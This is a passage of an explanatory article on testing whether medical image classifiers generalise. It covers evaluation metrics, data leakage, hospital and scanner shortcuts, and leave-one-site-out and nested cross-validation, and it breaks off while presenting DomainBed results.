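# Testing whether a medical image classifier generalises: leave-one-site-out evaluation and its limits in small clinical datasets

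## What does it mean for a medical image classifier to generalise?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a retinal scan or a digitised slide of stomach tissue, and returns a score for how likely it is to show a given disease. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* describes these as stacks of layers, each of which turns its input into a slightly more abstract form. In the convolutional networks common in imaging, small filters slide across the picture and pick out edges, textures and curves, which deeper layers then combine. The network learns to recognise the disease from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Developers supply images with the accepted diagnosis for each, called the "reference standard", which might be a specialist's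 reading or a biopsy result. A training procedure then adjusts the network until its scores match those diagnoses.

A network can fit its training images very closely and still do badly on others. It generalises to the extent that it keeps its performance on images that were not used to build it. These may come from a new patient, hospital, machine or year, so whether a classifier generalises depends on which kind of new image is meant and on what counts as good performance.

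### From a score to a decision

A score becomes a decision once someone fixes a threshold. The classifier then calls every case at or above the threshold positive and every case below it negative. Comparing those calls with the reference standard gives four counts, which fit in a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, work through one with 100 diseased and 100 healthy cases:

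| | Classifier calls it positive | Classifier calls it negative |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 68 (true positives) | 32 (false negatives) |
| Disease absent | 4 (false positives) | 96 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier detects, here 68%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly labels negative, here 96%. A lower threshold would catch some of the 32 missed cases but also flag more healthy people, so raising one measure usually lowers the other. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, here 164 out of 200, or 82%.

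A clinician looking at a positive result wants to know how often positive results are correct. In this table, 68 out of 72 are, or 94%. Baygin and colleagues then keep the same classifier and threshold but change the patients to 100 diseased and 1,900 healthy. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but false positives rise from 4 to 76, and only 47% of positive results are now correct. A hospital's case mix, meaning the makeup of its patients, particularly how common and how severe the disease is among them, can therefore halve the proportion of positive results that are correct without any change in the classifier.

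Choosing the threshold is more a medical question than a statistical one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

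Because thresholds vary like this, researchers usually also report a measure that doesn't need one. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One can compute the AUC by pairing every diseased case with every healthy one and taking the fraction of pairs in which the diseased case scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The 200 cases above make 10,000 such pairs, and their AUC of 0.934 means that the diseased case scores higher in about 9,340 of them. The AUC is also 0.934 in the group with 1,900 healthy patients, since the extra patients have the same spread of scores as the original 100 healthy patients.

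The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration, which does depend on the size of the scores, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should turn out to have the disease. If 40% do, the classifier is badly calibrated, however well it ranks patients. In a new setting, a classifier can still rank patients well but lose its calibration, or the reverse. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) think calibration is more likely to suffer.

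### Five claims, five things to withhold

Saying that a classifier generalises can mean at least five things. Testing each one requires keeping different data out of training.

| Claim: the classifier works on... | What researchers must withhold from training |
|---|---|
| new patients at the same hospital | every image of the test patients |
| a new hospital | every image from that hospital |
| a new scanner | every image from that scanner model or manufacturer, at whichever hospital |
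| a new region | every hospital in that region |
| later years | every image taken after a cut-off date |

Baygin and colleagues' rule is to decide first what will be new when the classifier is in use, then withhold that from training. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) distinguish reproducibility, which means accurate predictions for new patients from the same population, from transportability, which means accurate predictions in a different but related population. Reproducibility is weak evidence of transportability because hospitals differ in scanners, imaging protocols, image compression, patients and labelling practices, as *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (2026) notes.

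Generalising to new hospitals is easy to confuse with generalising to new equipment. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) compares classifiers on stomach-tissue slides from five Korean hospitals, two of which scanned their slides at 40× magnification and three at 20×. Withholding one of the 40× hospitals tests the classifier on a new hospital, but the training data still includes 40× slides from the other. Researchers would have to withhold both to test the classifier on an unfamiliar magnification.

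Whole regions can be withheld in the same way. Collins and colleagues describe how the developers of ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts deterioration in patients with covid-19, withheld each of nine UK regions in turn and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.77. This is good evidence of how the model performs across UK regions, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in another country. Testing that would mean withholding whole countries, as the developers of some HIV models did with Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi.

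A classifier's performance can decline over time even at the hospital where it was trained, so generalisation over time needs a separate test. The FDA uses the term "data drift" for changes over time in the data that reach a deployed model, for example through shifts in patients, disease trends or data collection methods. Efthimiou and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a 1999 model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. It consistently overestimated mortality in data from 2001 to 2011, and its calibration worsened over that period.

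A common word for any unit that researchers withhold whole, whether a hospital, a region, or a scanner model or manufacturer, is "site".

### Training, tuning and test data

Developers divide their images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's internal numbers, the tuning set to choose things like the network's design, when to stop training and where to put the threshold, and the test set only to measure performance. If information from the test set gets into training or tuning, which researchers call leakage, the measured performance tends to be too high. This can happen even if the test diagnoses stay hidden, for example when developers rescale all the images by an average computed over the whole dataset, including the test images.

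Machine-learning researchers traditionally call the data used for tuning the "validation" set, whereas in medicine "validation" usually means the test. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (2020) reports that 58.7% of the papers it examined used the word for tuning alone. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in the reporting guideline *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, discourage the word and prefer "internal testing" and "external testing".

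When data are scarce, setting aside a single fixed test set leaves too few cases for training, and the result depends heavily on which cases are in it. Random cross-validation instead tests on every patient. Researchers randomly assign patients to groups, or folds, usually five or ten. They train on all the folds but one, test on the one left out, repeat until every fold has been tested, and average the results. Each patient's prediction therefore comes from a model that was not trained on that patient. However, random assignment scatters each hospital's patients across the folds, so every hospital contributes to both training and testing, and the average estimates performance on new patients at hospitals already in the training data. Baygin and colleagues accept this as the right estimate for a classifier that will serve the same mix of hospitals. They also warn that repeating the procedure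 with new random folds makes the estimate more stable but does not make it an estimate of performance at a new hospital.

### Keeping a patient's images together

Random splits have to assign whole patients, not individual images, to the training or test set. In optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images tissue in thin cross-sections, neighbouring cross-sections lie micrometres apart and look almost identical, even in their noise. If one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, a network can score well by matching the two, even if it has learned little about the disease.

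Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, measured the effect by training the same network design under both kinds of split. On a three-class task using 3,231 public retinal images from 45 people, splitting image by image gave an AUC of 0.985 and an accuracy of 90%. When they kept each person's images together, the AUC fell to 0.817 and the accuracy to 60%. On breast tissue the accuracy fell only from 98% to 94%, which they attribute partly to an easier task. The size of the inflation is therefore hard to predict, so a reader cannot correct the results of a paper that split by image by subtracting a standard amount.

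The error is also common. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026), a review of dental X-ray classifiers, could confirm patient-level splitting in only four of sixteen publications. In heart imaging, *More slices, less truth* (2022) observes that reported accuracies are usually above 95% for classifiers tested on random images and 60% to 90% for those tested on separate patients, though the two groups of papers may well differ in other ways. Tejani and colleagues ask authors to state the level at which their portions are separate, which should generally be the patient level or higher. Baygin and colleagues allow an exception where the intended use involves a known patient, such as judging a second eye after the first has contributed to training.

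### Between internal and external validation

Internal validation, such as random cross-validation, estimates performance in the population that supplied the development data. External validation tests a finished, unchanged model on data from a site not involved in its development. Van Calster and colleagues also count data from a different period. Testing on a randomly held-back fifth of the patients is not external validation. Researchers often call such a test set independent, but Collins and colleagues consider this a misnomer because the test and development data come from the same source.

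Leave-one-site-out testing falls between internal and external validation. Researchers withhold each site in turn, train on the rest and test on the one withheld. Medical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. The test site is new to the model being tested, as in external validation, but all the sites belong to the development dataset and the final model is not tested, as in internal validation. With five hospitals, the procedure trains five temporary models, each without data from one hospital. Efthimiou and colleagues advise developers to build the final model on patients from every hospital, which leaves no unused hospital in the dataset to test it on.

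During model development, Collins and colleagues nevertheless prefer this design to permanently setting one hospital aside. It uses all the data and shows how much performance varies from place to place, which a single test hospital cannot show. They would leave external validation to later studies, each for a particular target population, and they do not expect any number of such studies to prove a model valid everywhere.

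### Images, patients and sites

The size of an imaging dataset can be counted in several ways. The counts can differ greatly, and which one matters depends on the claim being made. The breast-tissue set that Tampu and colleagues used has 18,480 images from 45 people. A widely used malaria set has 27,558 images of single blood cells, which come from about 200 patient slides according to *MalariaNet* (2026).

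For a claim about new patients, Baygin and colleagues give a rough formula for how many independent cases a set of *N* images is worth:

*N*_eff ≈ *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the average number of images per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between images of the same patient. Their example uses 600 segments of brain-wave recordings, 20 from each of 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6. The 600 segments carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, every further segment from a person would repeat the first, and the 600 would carry only as much information as 30 independent segments, one per person.

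For a claim about how a classifier performs at new hospitals, the sample size is the number of hospitals, which is much smaller than the number of images. Baygin and colleagues count ten thousand images from three hospitals as only three experiments in moving a classifier to a new place. The Korean stomach-tissue dataset has 5,036 slides but allows only five such experiments, and they are very unequal in size, since the largest hospital supplied 2,636 slides and the smallest 198. Collecting more slides from the same five hospitals would make the estimate for each one more precise but would not add to the number of experiments.

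## Why can an accurate classifier fail at another hospital?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what was, to their knowledge, the first test of whether a radiology network keeps its performance at outside hospitals. They gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained one network design to detect signs of pneumonia, first on NIH films, then on Mount Sinai films, then on both, and kept a fifth of the patients at each of those two hospitals for testing. Indiana's films served only as a test of the pneumonia networks. The AUCs were:

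| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network had a lower AUC at the other large hospital than on new patients at its own, by 0.055 for the NIH network and 0.085 for the Mount Sinai one. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but this is weak evidence that they work as well there, because Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network's AUC at Indiana (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

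Zech and colleagues trained a network on films from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on pooled test films from the two hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana, which they counted as the third significant drop in five comparisons. Yet 0.815 is higher than the same network's AUC within either NIH or Mount Sinai. The 0.931 depended heavily on the network's ability to tell the two hospitals apart.

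The three institutions differ in many ways at once, and Zech and colleagues could not say how much each difference contributed. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, separate such differences by where they arise: in the patients, in how the disease shows in the body, in how people label the images, and in how machines record them. To these one can add shortcuts, which are image features that predict the label in the training data without being signs of the disease. The causes do different kinds of damage:

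| What differs at the new hospital | AUC | Calibration | The old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how common the disease is | unchanged | wrong | same sensitivity and specificity, but perhaps no longer the best compromise |
| How severe the disease is, or what else the patients have | rises or falls | usually wrong | different sensitivity and specificity |
| Labelling practice | measured value changes | looks wrong | measured sensitivity and specificity change |
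| A scanner that shifts all scores up or down | unchanged | wrong | different sensitivity and specificity |
| A scanner that alters the features the network uses | usually falls | wrong | different sensitivity and specificity |
| A shortcut that no longer works | falls | wrong | different sensitivity and specificity |

### How common and how severe the disease is

Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. If two hospitals differ only in this respect, the AUC stays the same, as it did when 1,800 more healthy patients joined the earlier example. The predicted probabilities do go wrong, because a probability reflects both the evidence in the image and how common the disease was in the training data. The correction is simple in terms of odds, meaning *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. If *π* is the prevalence at each hospital, then

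new odds = old odds × [*π*_new / (1 − *π*_new)] ÷ [*π*_old / (1 − *π*_old)]

Going from Mount Sinai's prevalence to NIH's multiplies the odds by about 0.023, so a film with a predicted risk of 50% at Mount Sinai should get a prediction of about 2% at NIH. Every film's odds change by the same factor, so their ranking by risk stays the same. Zech and colleagues found that real networks erred in the expected directions. The calibration slope, which is 1 when observed frequencies rise in step with predictions, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai.

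Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, isolated the effect of changes in prevalence in 30 medical classification tasks. They trained a network for each task, then resampled the test images so that the most common class became up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error grew with the mismatch in prevalence, and thresholds tuned on balanced data were no longer optimal, but the AUC did not change. Recalibrating with an estimate of the new prevalence, which requires no labelled images from the new hospital, cut the average penalty assigned to wrong decisions by 25%. Few researchers seem to do this; of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

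Severity is harder to deal with because it changes the AUC itself. A dense pneumonia is easier to tell from a clear chest than a faint early one, so a hospital with milder cases has more pairs of films, one with the disease and one without, that are hard to rank correctly. The AUC also depends on the patients without the disease. Most of Mount Sinai's films came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and 46% of its films showed fluid around the lungs. All of Indiana's films came from outpatients, and under 4% showed such fluid. Healthy-looking chests may well be easier to tell from pneumonia than chests with other diseases, which would be one reason a classifier might do better at a new hospital than at its own. Castro and colleagues see no general way to correct for a change in how a disease manifests without strong assumptions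 about what the change is.

### Labelling practice

Part of Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate probably came from its labels. A program trained on 405 hand-labelled radiology reports assigned the labels from the reports. It counted a film as positive when the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. The labels at NIH and Indiana were stricter.

Differences in how hospitals label films can lower a measured AUC even if the classifier and the patients stay the same. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.90 against correct labels, but one in five of the films that a hospital labels positive shows no disease. If these films score like other healthy films, they rank above a negative film only half the time, and the measured AUC is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82. Loose labels in the training data can also cause the network to learn one hospital's definition of the disease.

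Castro and colleagues give the example of an international project in which centres use slightly different grading scales, or trainees label the images at one centre and senior radiologists label them at another. Changing the classifier's threshold does not correct these differences, so the centres may have to relabel at least some of their images to a common standard, which is slow.

### Scanners, protocols and image processing

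A network's only input is pixel values, which depend on the machine as well as the patient. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), timing settings determine the contrast between tissues. In X-ray imaging, the beam's energy, the detector and the manufacturer's processing software affect brightness and sharpness. A network trained to recognise a tumour's edge under one set of conditions may respond differently to the same edge under another.

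In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect across several kinds of imaging. They divided each of seven public datasets into two groups by scanner manufacturer, trained a network on one group, and tested it on new patients from both. They repeated this ten times with different random splits. The AUC was lower on the scanners not used in training in ten of the thirteen comparisons they tabulate.

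| Imaging type | Datasets | Average change in AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 2 | −0.097 | −0.286 to +0.005 |
| X-ray | 1 | −0.067 | −0.116 to −0.018 |
| Computed tomography (CT) | 4 | −0.02 | −0.056 to +0.013 |

Guo and colleagues suggest that CT suffers least because its acquisition settings are more standardised. That is plausible, but there is little evidence for the ranking of the three imaging types. The score of a prostate MRI network trained on Siemens scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505, which is chance level, on other manufacturers' scans. Without that one result, the average MRI change would be about −0.034, a smaller drop than for X-rays. The two scanner groups also contain different patients, which may explain some of the changes. There is better evidence that performance usually drops on an unfamiliar scanner, by an amount that is hard to predict.

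A smaller Spanish experiment tried to separate the effect of the X-ray machine from that of the hospital. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a covid-19 classifier on 300 chest X-rays from a Fujifilm machine at one hospital. The AUC fell by 0.098 at a second hospital with the same Fujifilm model. It fell by a further 0.091 on that hospital's Carestream machine, which processes images differently, and by another 0.146 on its General Electric machine, where the classifier did no better than chance. They attribute the last drop to the General Electric detector, which converts X-ray dose into brightness linearly, while the other two do so logarithmically. But that machine also processes images differently, which may also contribute to the drop. Each test set held only 94 images,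 so the sizes of all three drops are rough estimates.

A new scanner can also make a classifier's threshold unsuitable without affecting how well the classifier ranks cases. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) used mammograms from Hologic machines to set a breast-cancer classifier's threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity. They then applied the classifier, with the same threshold, to images from three other manufacturers' machines. The AUC remained similar, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted for all three manufacturers.

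The worst result came from an IMS Giotto scanner in Hungary, where sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.295. This measure is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Roschewitz and colleagues then raised it to 0.651 by rescaling the scores so that their distribution matched the one on the Hologic machines. They used no diagnoses from the new scanner, and images from about 250 women were enough. A simulated software update that sharpened the images from an existing scanner caused a similar sudden shift.

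This kind of threshold drift seems to be common. In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, thresholds chosen to give 90% sensitivity in one dataset gave between 74% and 97% across the datasets, even though the several institutions used the same vendor's scanners. When Google tested its mammography system at 12 screening sites, without letting it affect care, the threshold needed recalibrating because the data had shifted, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Most evaluations of AI in breast screening use one site and one vendor's device, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, so many studies could not have detected such a problem.

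Mammography machines vary a good deal. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 systems, most of those in the UK screening programme, and lists a range of software versions, processing settings and doses. It did not measure how these differences affect any classifier.

Rescaling the scores works only if the shift comes from the scanner. If the new hospital has a higher rate of cancer, its scores should be higher on average, and forcing them back to the old distribution would make the classifier miss real cases. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) makes this point and proposes a method for telling the two situations apart before anyone applies a correction.

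### Shortcuts that reveal the hospital or department

The mix of films from the two hospitals helps explain the AUC of 0.931 that Zech and colleagues obtained on the combined films. Mount Sinai supplied most of the films with pneumonia and NIH most of the films without it. In roughly three quarters of the pairs of one film with pneumonia and one without, the first therefore came from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A network can order these pairs correctly just by telling the two hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues also scored every film by its hospital's average pneumonia rate, ignoring the image. This rule had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined films, but it is no better than chance within either hospital because every film there gets the same score.

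A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of NIH's test films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

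Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai films came from an inpatient or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so even a classifier built for a single hospital can use signs of the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

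Zech and colleagues built five training sets to test whether the pneumonia network would use such clues. Each set had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals combined | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
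| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal prevalence, the network did about as well at Indiana as on the combined films. The more strongly a film's hospital predicted disease, the better the combined result and the further Indiana fell below it. The gap was significant for all four sets with unequal prevalence. It is less certain that performance at Indiana itself got worse, because the interval for the last row (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that uneven prevalence inflates the internal result, but weaker evidence that it makes the classifier perform worse elsewhere.

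Later work has mostly supported this. Members of the same group reported a similar problem with hip images in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019).

Covid-19 classifiers were a more extreme case, because many developers took their positive films from one source and their negative films from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data of this kind and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on films from other hospitals. Swapping the left and right markers between a positive and a negative film changed the predicted odds of covid-19 by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. To check whether labelling could explain the drop in performance, the researchers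 also counted an outside film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the drop remained.

Removing the obvious clues does not solve the problem. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, networks still picked up differences between data sources after the researchers cropped the films to the lungs. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which cropping cannot remove, can also be shortcuts.

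Adding more training data can make a classifier worse. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, first trained a classifier on exams from a Canadian screening programme, only 1.3% of which were suspicious. They then added abnormal exams from two outside collections to the training data, while all the normal exams still came from the Canadian programme. The AUC on Canadian test patients fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. A classifier could tell the three collections apart almost perfectly, even after identical preprocessing, so during training the look of an outside collection was in effect a sign of cancer.

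DeGrave and colleagues add that some shortcuts keep working at new hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back, in external data as well as in data from their training source. If either is correlated with the disease at both hospitals, it will raise the external AUC too. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube may score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who most need the diagnosis. Good results at a new hospital are therefore evidence only against shortcuts peculiar to the old one.

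### What the site-recognition test can and cannot show

Researchers can look for hospital clues directly by training a model to predict which hospital an image came from. They usually freeze a trained network and extract its features, the numbers that its inner layers compute for each image. They then fit a simple classifier to predict the hospital from those features and test it on other images. If it does no better than chance, at least a simple classifier cannot identify the hospital from the features, but a high score is harder to interpret.

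Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested how well the centre could be identified from brain MRI scans of 546 people at six centres, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network already trained on about 41,000 brain scans scored 0.948, and a copy with random, untrained weights scored 0.956. The raw scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values and used without any network, scored 0.95. The centres could be distinguished from the scans alone, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a network learned anything about hospitals during training. Rahbar recommends reporting the untrained and raw-image scores alongside every such test.

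Even if a network's features reveal which hospital an image came from, its diagnosis may not depend on that information. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examines a network that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. A simple classifier could recognise the scanner from the network's features with an AUC of 0.914, and the hospital with an AUC of 0.770. But the combinations of features that indicated the scanner barely overlapped with those the network used for its own task. The overlap grew when the researchers arranged the training data so that most images of each body part came from one scanner. The network therefore used the scanner information more when it helped predict the body part.

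A more direct check is to compare how well the classifier ranks images when a suspect variable points towards the right answer and when it points away from it. *DDxBasis* (2026) did this for a chest X-ray classifier. For view position the AUC differed by 0.225, so the classifier clearly relied on it. For film rotation the difference was 0.046, just under the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. The gap remained after they filled in the black corners that rotation leaves on a film, so the classifier was not using the corners.

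If hospital clues were the main obstacle, removing them should help a classifier transfer. Bouaziz and Chebouba tested this in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*. They trained a network on unlabelled films from NIH and Stanford, froze it, and fitted a simple pneumonia classifier to its features using NIH's labels. In a second version, they also penalised the network during the unlabelled training for features that revealed which hospital a film came from.

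| Network | Hospital named correctly (chance is 50%) | Pneumonia AUC on outside test films |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unlabelled films from both hospitals | 98.9% | 0.780 ± 0.020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 85.0% | 0.724 ± 0.096 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs. The penalty made the hospital harder to recognise but did not reliably improve the diagnosis, and made the results much less stable. The unlabelled training itself did help, since a network that had learned only from everyday photographs had an AUC of 0.674 on the same films. On Stanford's test films the penalty seemed to raise the AUC to 0.80, but only eight of those 202 films showed pneumonia.

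The main test set is also weak because its films come from a competition whose organisers took them from the NIH collection and had radiologists relabel them. The experiment therefore tests new labels and a new selection of films more than a new hospital. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that less site information must mean better transfer. Rahbar obtained a compatible result on brain scans, where removing nearly all the recoverable site information did not significantly improve predictions of sex or autism at withheld centres.

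One reason may be that site and disease are often linked. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, notes that differences between scanners or hospitals can coincide with real differences in severity and referral as well as with irrelevant ones, so removing information about the hospital may also remove information about the disease. In an experiment on tissue slides that the review describes, however, the AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

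## How is a leave-one-site-out test carried out?

Leave-one-site-out testing can expose a shortcut specific to one hospital only if nothing about that hospital has influenced the model being tested. A hospital's images influence the model when developers train on them, and also when developers look at them to choose a network design, rescale brightness or set a threshold. Much of the procedure therefore consists of setting those images aside before any of these steps.

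### The steps

1. Define the site. Decide whether the claim concerns new hospitals, regions or scanners, and record which site every image belongs to.
2. Remove patients shared between sites. Search for the same person, and the same image, under different sites, and keep each shared patient at one site only.
3. Withhold one site, with all its images and diagnoses.
4. Develop a model on the other sites. This covers everything that learns from data: preprocessing, tuning, deciding when to stop training and setting the threshold.
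5. Test once. Apply the frozen model and its threshold to the withheld site, and save every patient's score.
6. Rotate. Discard the model, withhold the next site and develop a new model from the beginning. Continue until every site has had its turn.
7. Train the final model on all the sites, following the same recipe.

Checking for patients who appear at more than one site is easy to overlook. A patient referred from a small hospital to a large one may have scans at both, under different identification numbers. If one set of scans is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model is tested on a patient whose scans it was trained on.

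The scores measure the training procedure, since the final model itself is not tested. Baygin and colleagues stress that retraining on all the data does not create a new performance estimate, so the earlier scores remain the best guide to how the final model will perform. They may be slightly too low, because the final model is trained on data from one more hospital than any of the temporary models. But more data do not always help. The Canadian mammography classifier, for example, got worse after its developers added outside exams.

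de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, put a decision before the last step: developers go on to a final model if the average performance and its variation across sites both look adequate. They also note that the test is only as demanding as the differences between the sites. If patients are interchangeable across hospitals, withholding a hospital amounts to withholding a random group of patients, and the result is evidence of reproducibility but not of transportability.

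### Tuning without the test site

Developers have to use cases from the training sites to compare candidate settings, such as learning rates or network sizes. They can do this by withholding a second site, which makes the procedure a form of nested cross-validation. In the outer loop they withhold one site for testing, and in the inner loop they withhold each of the remaining sites in turn for tuning.

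Suppose there are five hospitals, A to E, and ten candidate settings. While hospital A is withheld for testing, the work is as follows:

| Train on | Then | Model fits |
|---|---|---|
| C, D, E | compare the ten settings on B | 10 |
| B, D, E | compare the ten settings on C | 10 |
| B, C, E | compare the ten settings on D | 10 |
| B, C, D | compare the ten settings on E | 10 |
| B, C, D, E, using the setting with the best average | test once on A | 1 |

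That makes 41 fits for one test hospital and 205 for all five. Baygin and colleagues give the general formula:

number of fits = *K*_outer × (*K*_inner × *S* + 1)

Here *K*_outer is the number of test sites, *K*_inner the number of tuning sites in each round, and *S* the number of settings. The example requires 5 × (4 × 10 + 1) = 205 fits. To choose a setting for the final model, developers can repeat the inner loop with all five hospitals, which takes another 51 fits, for a total of 256. Or they can apply a rule fixed in advance to the settings selected in the five rounds.

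The chosen setting may differ from one round to the next, which is acceptable because the test evaluates the whole procedure, including how it chooses settings. Frequent changes, however, suggest that the choice is unstable. For small datasets, Baygin and colleagues recommend a short list of plausible settings, since a longer list takes more computing time and makes it more likely that the chosen setting did well by luck.

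The inner loop is also a good place to choose the threshold. Its predictions for hospital B come from models that never trained on B, so they show how scores behave at a new hospital. A threshold based on randomly held-back patients reflects only hospitals the model trained on. Deciding when to stop training is harder, because the last fit in each round uses all four training hospitals and leaves none for monitoring. Developers can fix the length of training in advance, using the average length from the inner loop, or hold back some patients from each training hospital.

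The winning setting's average score in the inner loop tends to overestimate performance because it is the best of ten noisy averages. Scores from withheld sites have the same problem when developers use those sites to build the model. For example, de Jong and colleagues add predictors to a model one at a time, looking for good average performance across the withheld sites with little variation between them. This is a reasonable way to build a model that generalises to new sites, but it uses the withheld-site scores for tuning, so an independent estimate requires an outer loop around the whole search, or new data.

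Nesting is unnecessary if developers fixed every choice before they saw the data. With five hospitals, they then fit the model only five times for the test, plus once for the final model.

### Random patients, a training site or the test site?

Tuning on random patients held back from all the training hospitals takes less computation. With one such split per round, the example needs 5 × (10 + 1) = 55 fits instead of 205. Both methods keep the test hospital out of training and tuning, so both give a valid test, but they differ in how good a setting they are likely to find.

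Machine-learning researchers study this question as "domain generalisation", where a domain is much the same as a site. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced a testbed called DomainBed, which became a common reference point. It contained seven collections of non-medical images, such as photographs, drawings and handwritten digits, each divided into several domains. They withheld one domain at a time for testing, trained models on the others with 20 randomly drawn settings, and used three different rules to choose among the 20. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices.

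The table gives the results for ordinary training, without any special method for generalising. The last column leaves out one collection, Colored MNIST.

| The rule chooses the setting with the best accuracy on... | What the rule assumes | Average test accuracy | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| random held-back images from the training domains | test images resemble training images | 67.0% | 69.5% |
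| each training domain in turn, when withheld | training and test domains come from one wider population of domains | 63.8% | 68.7% |
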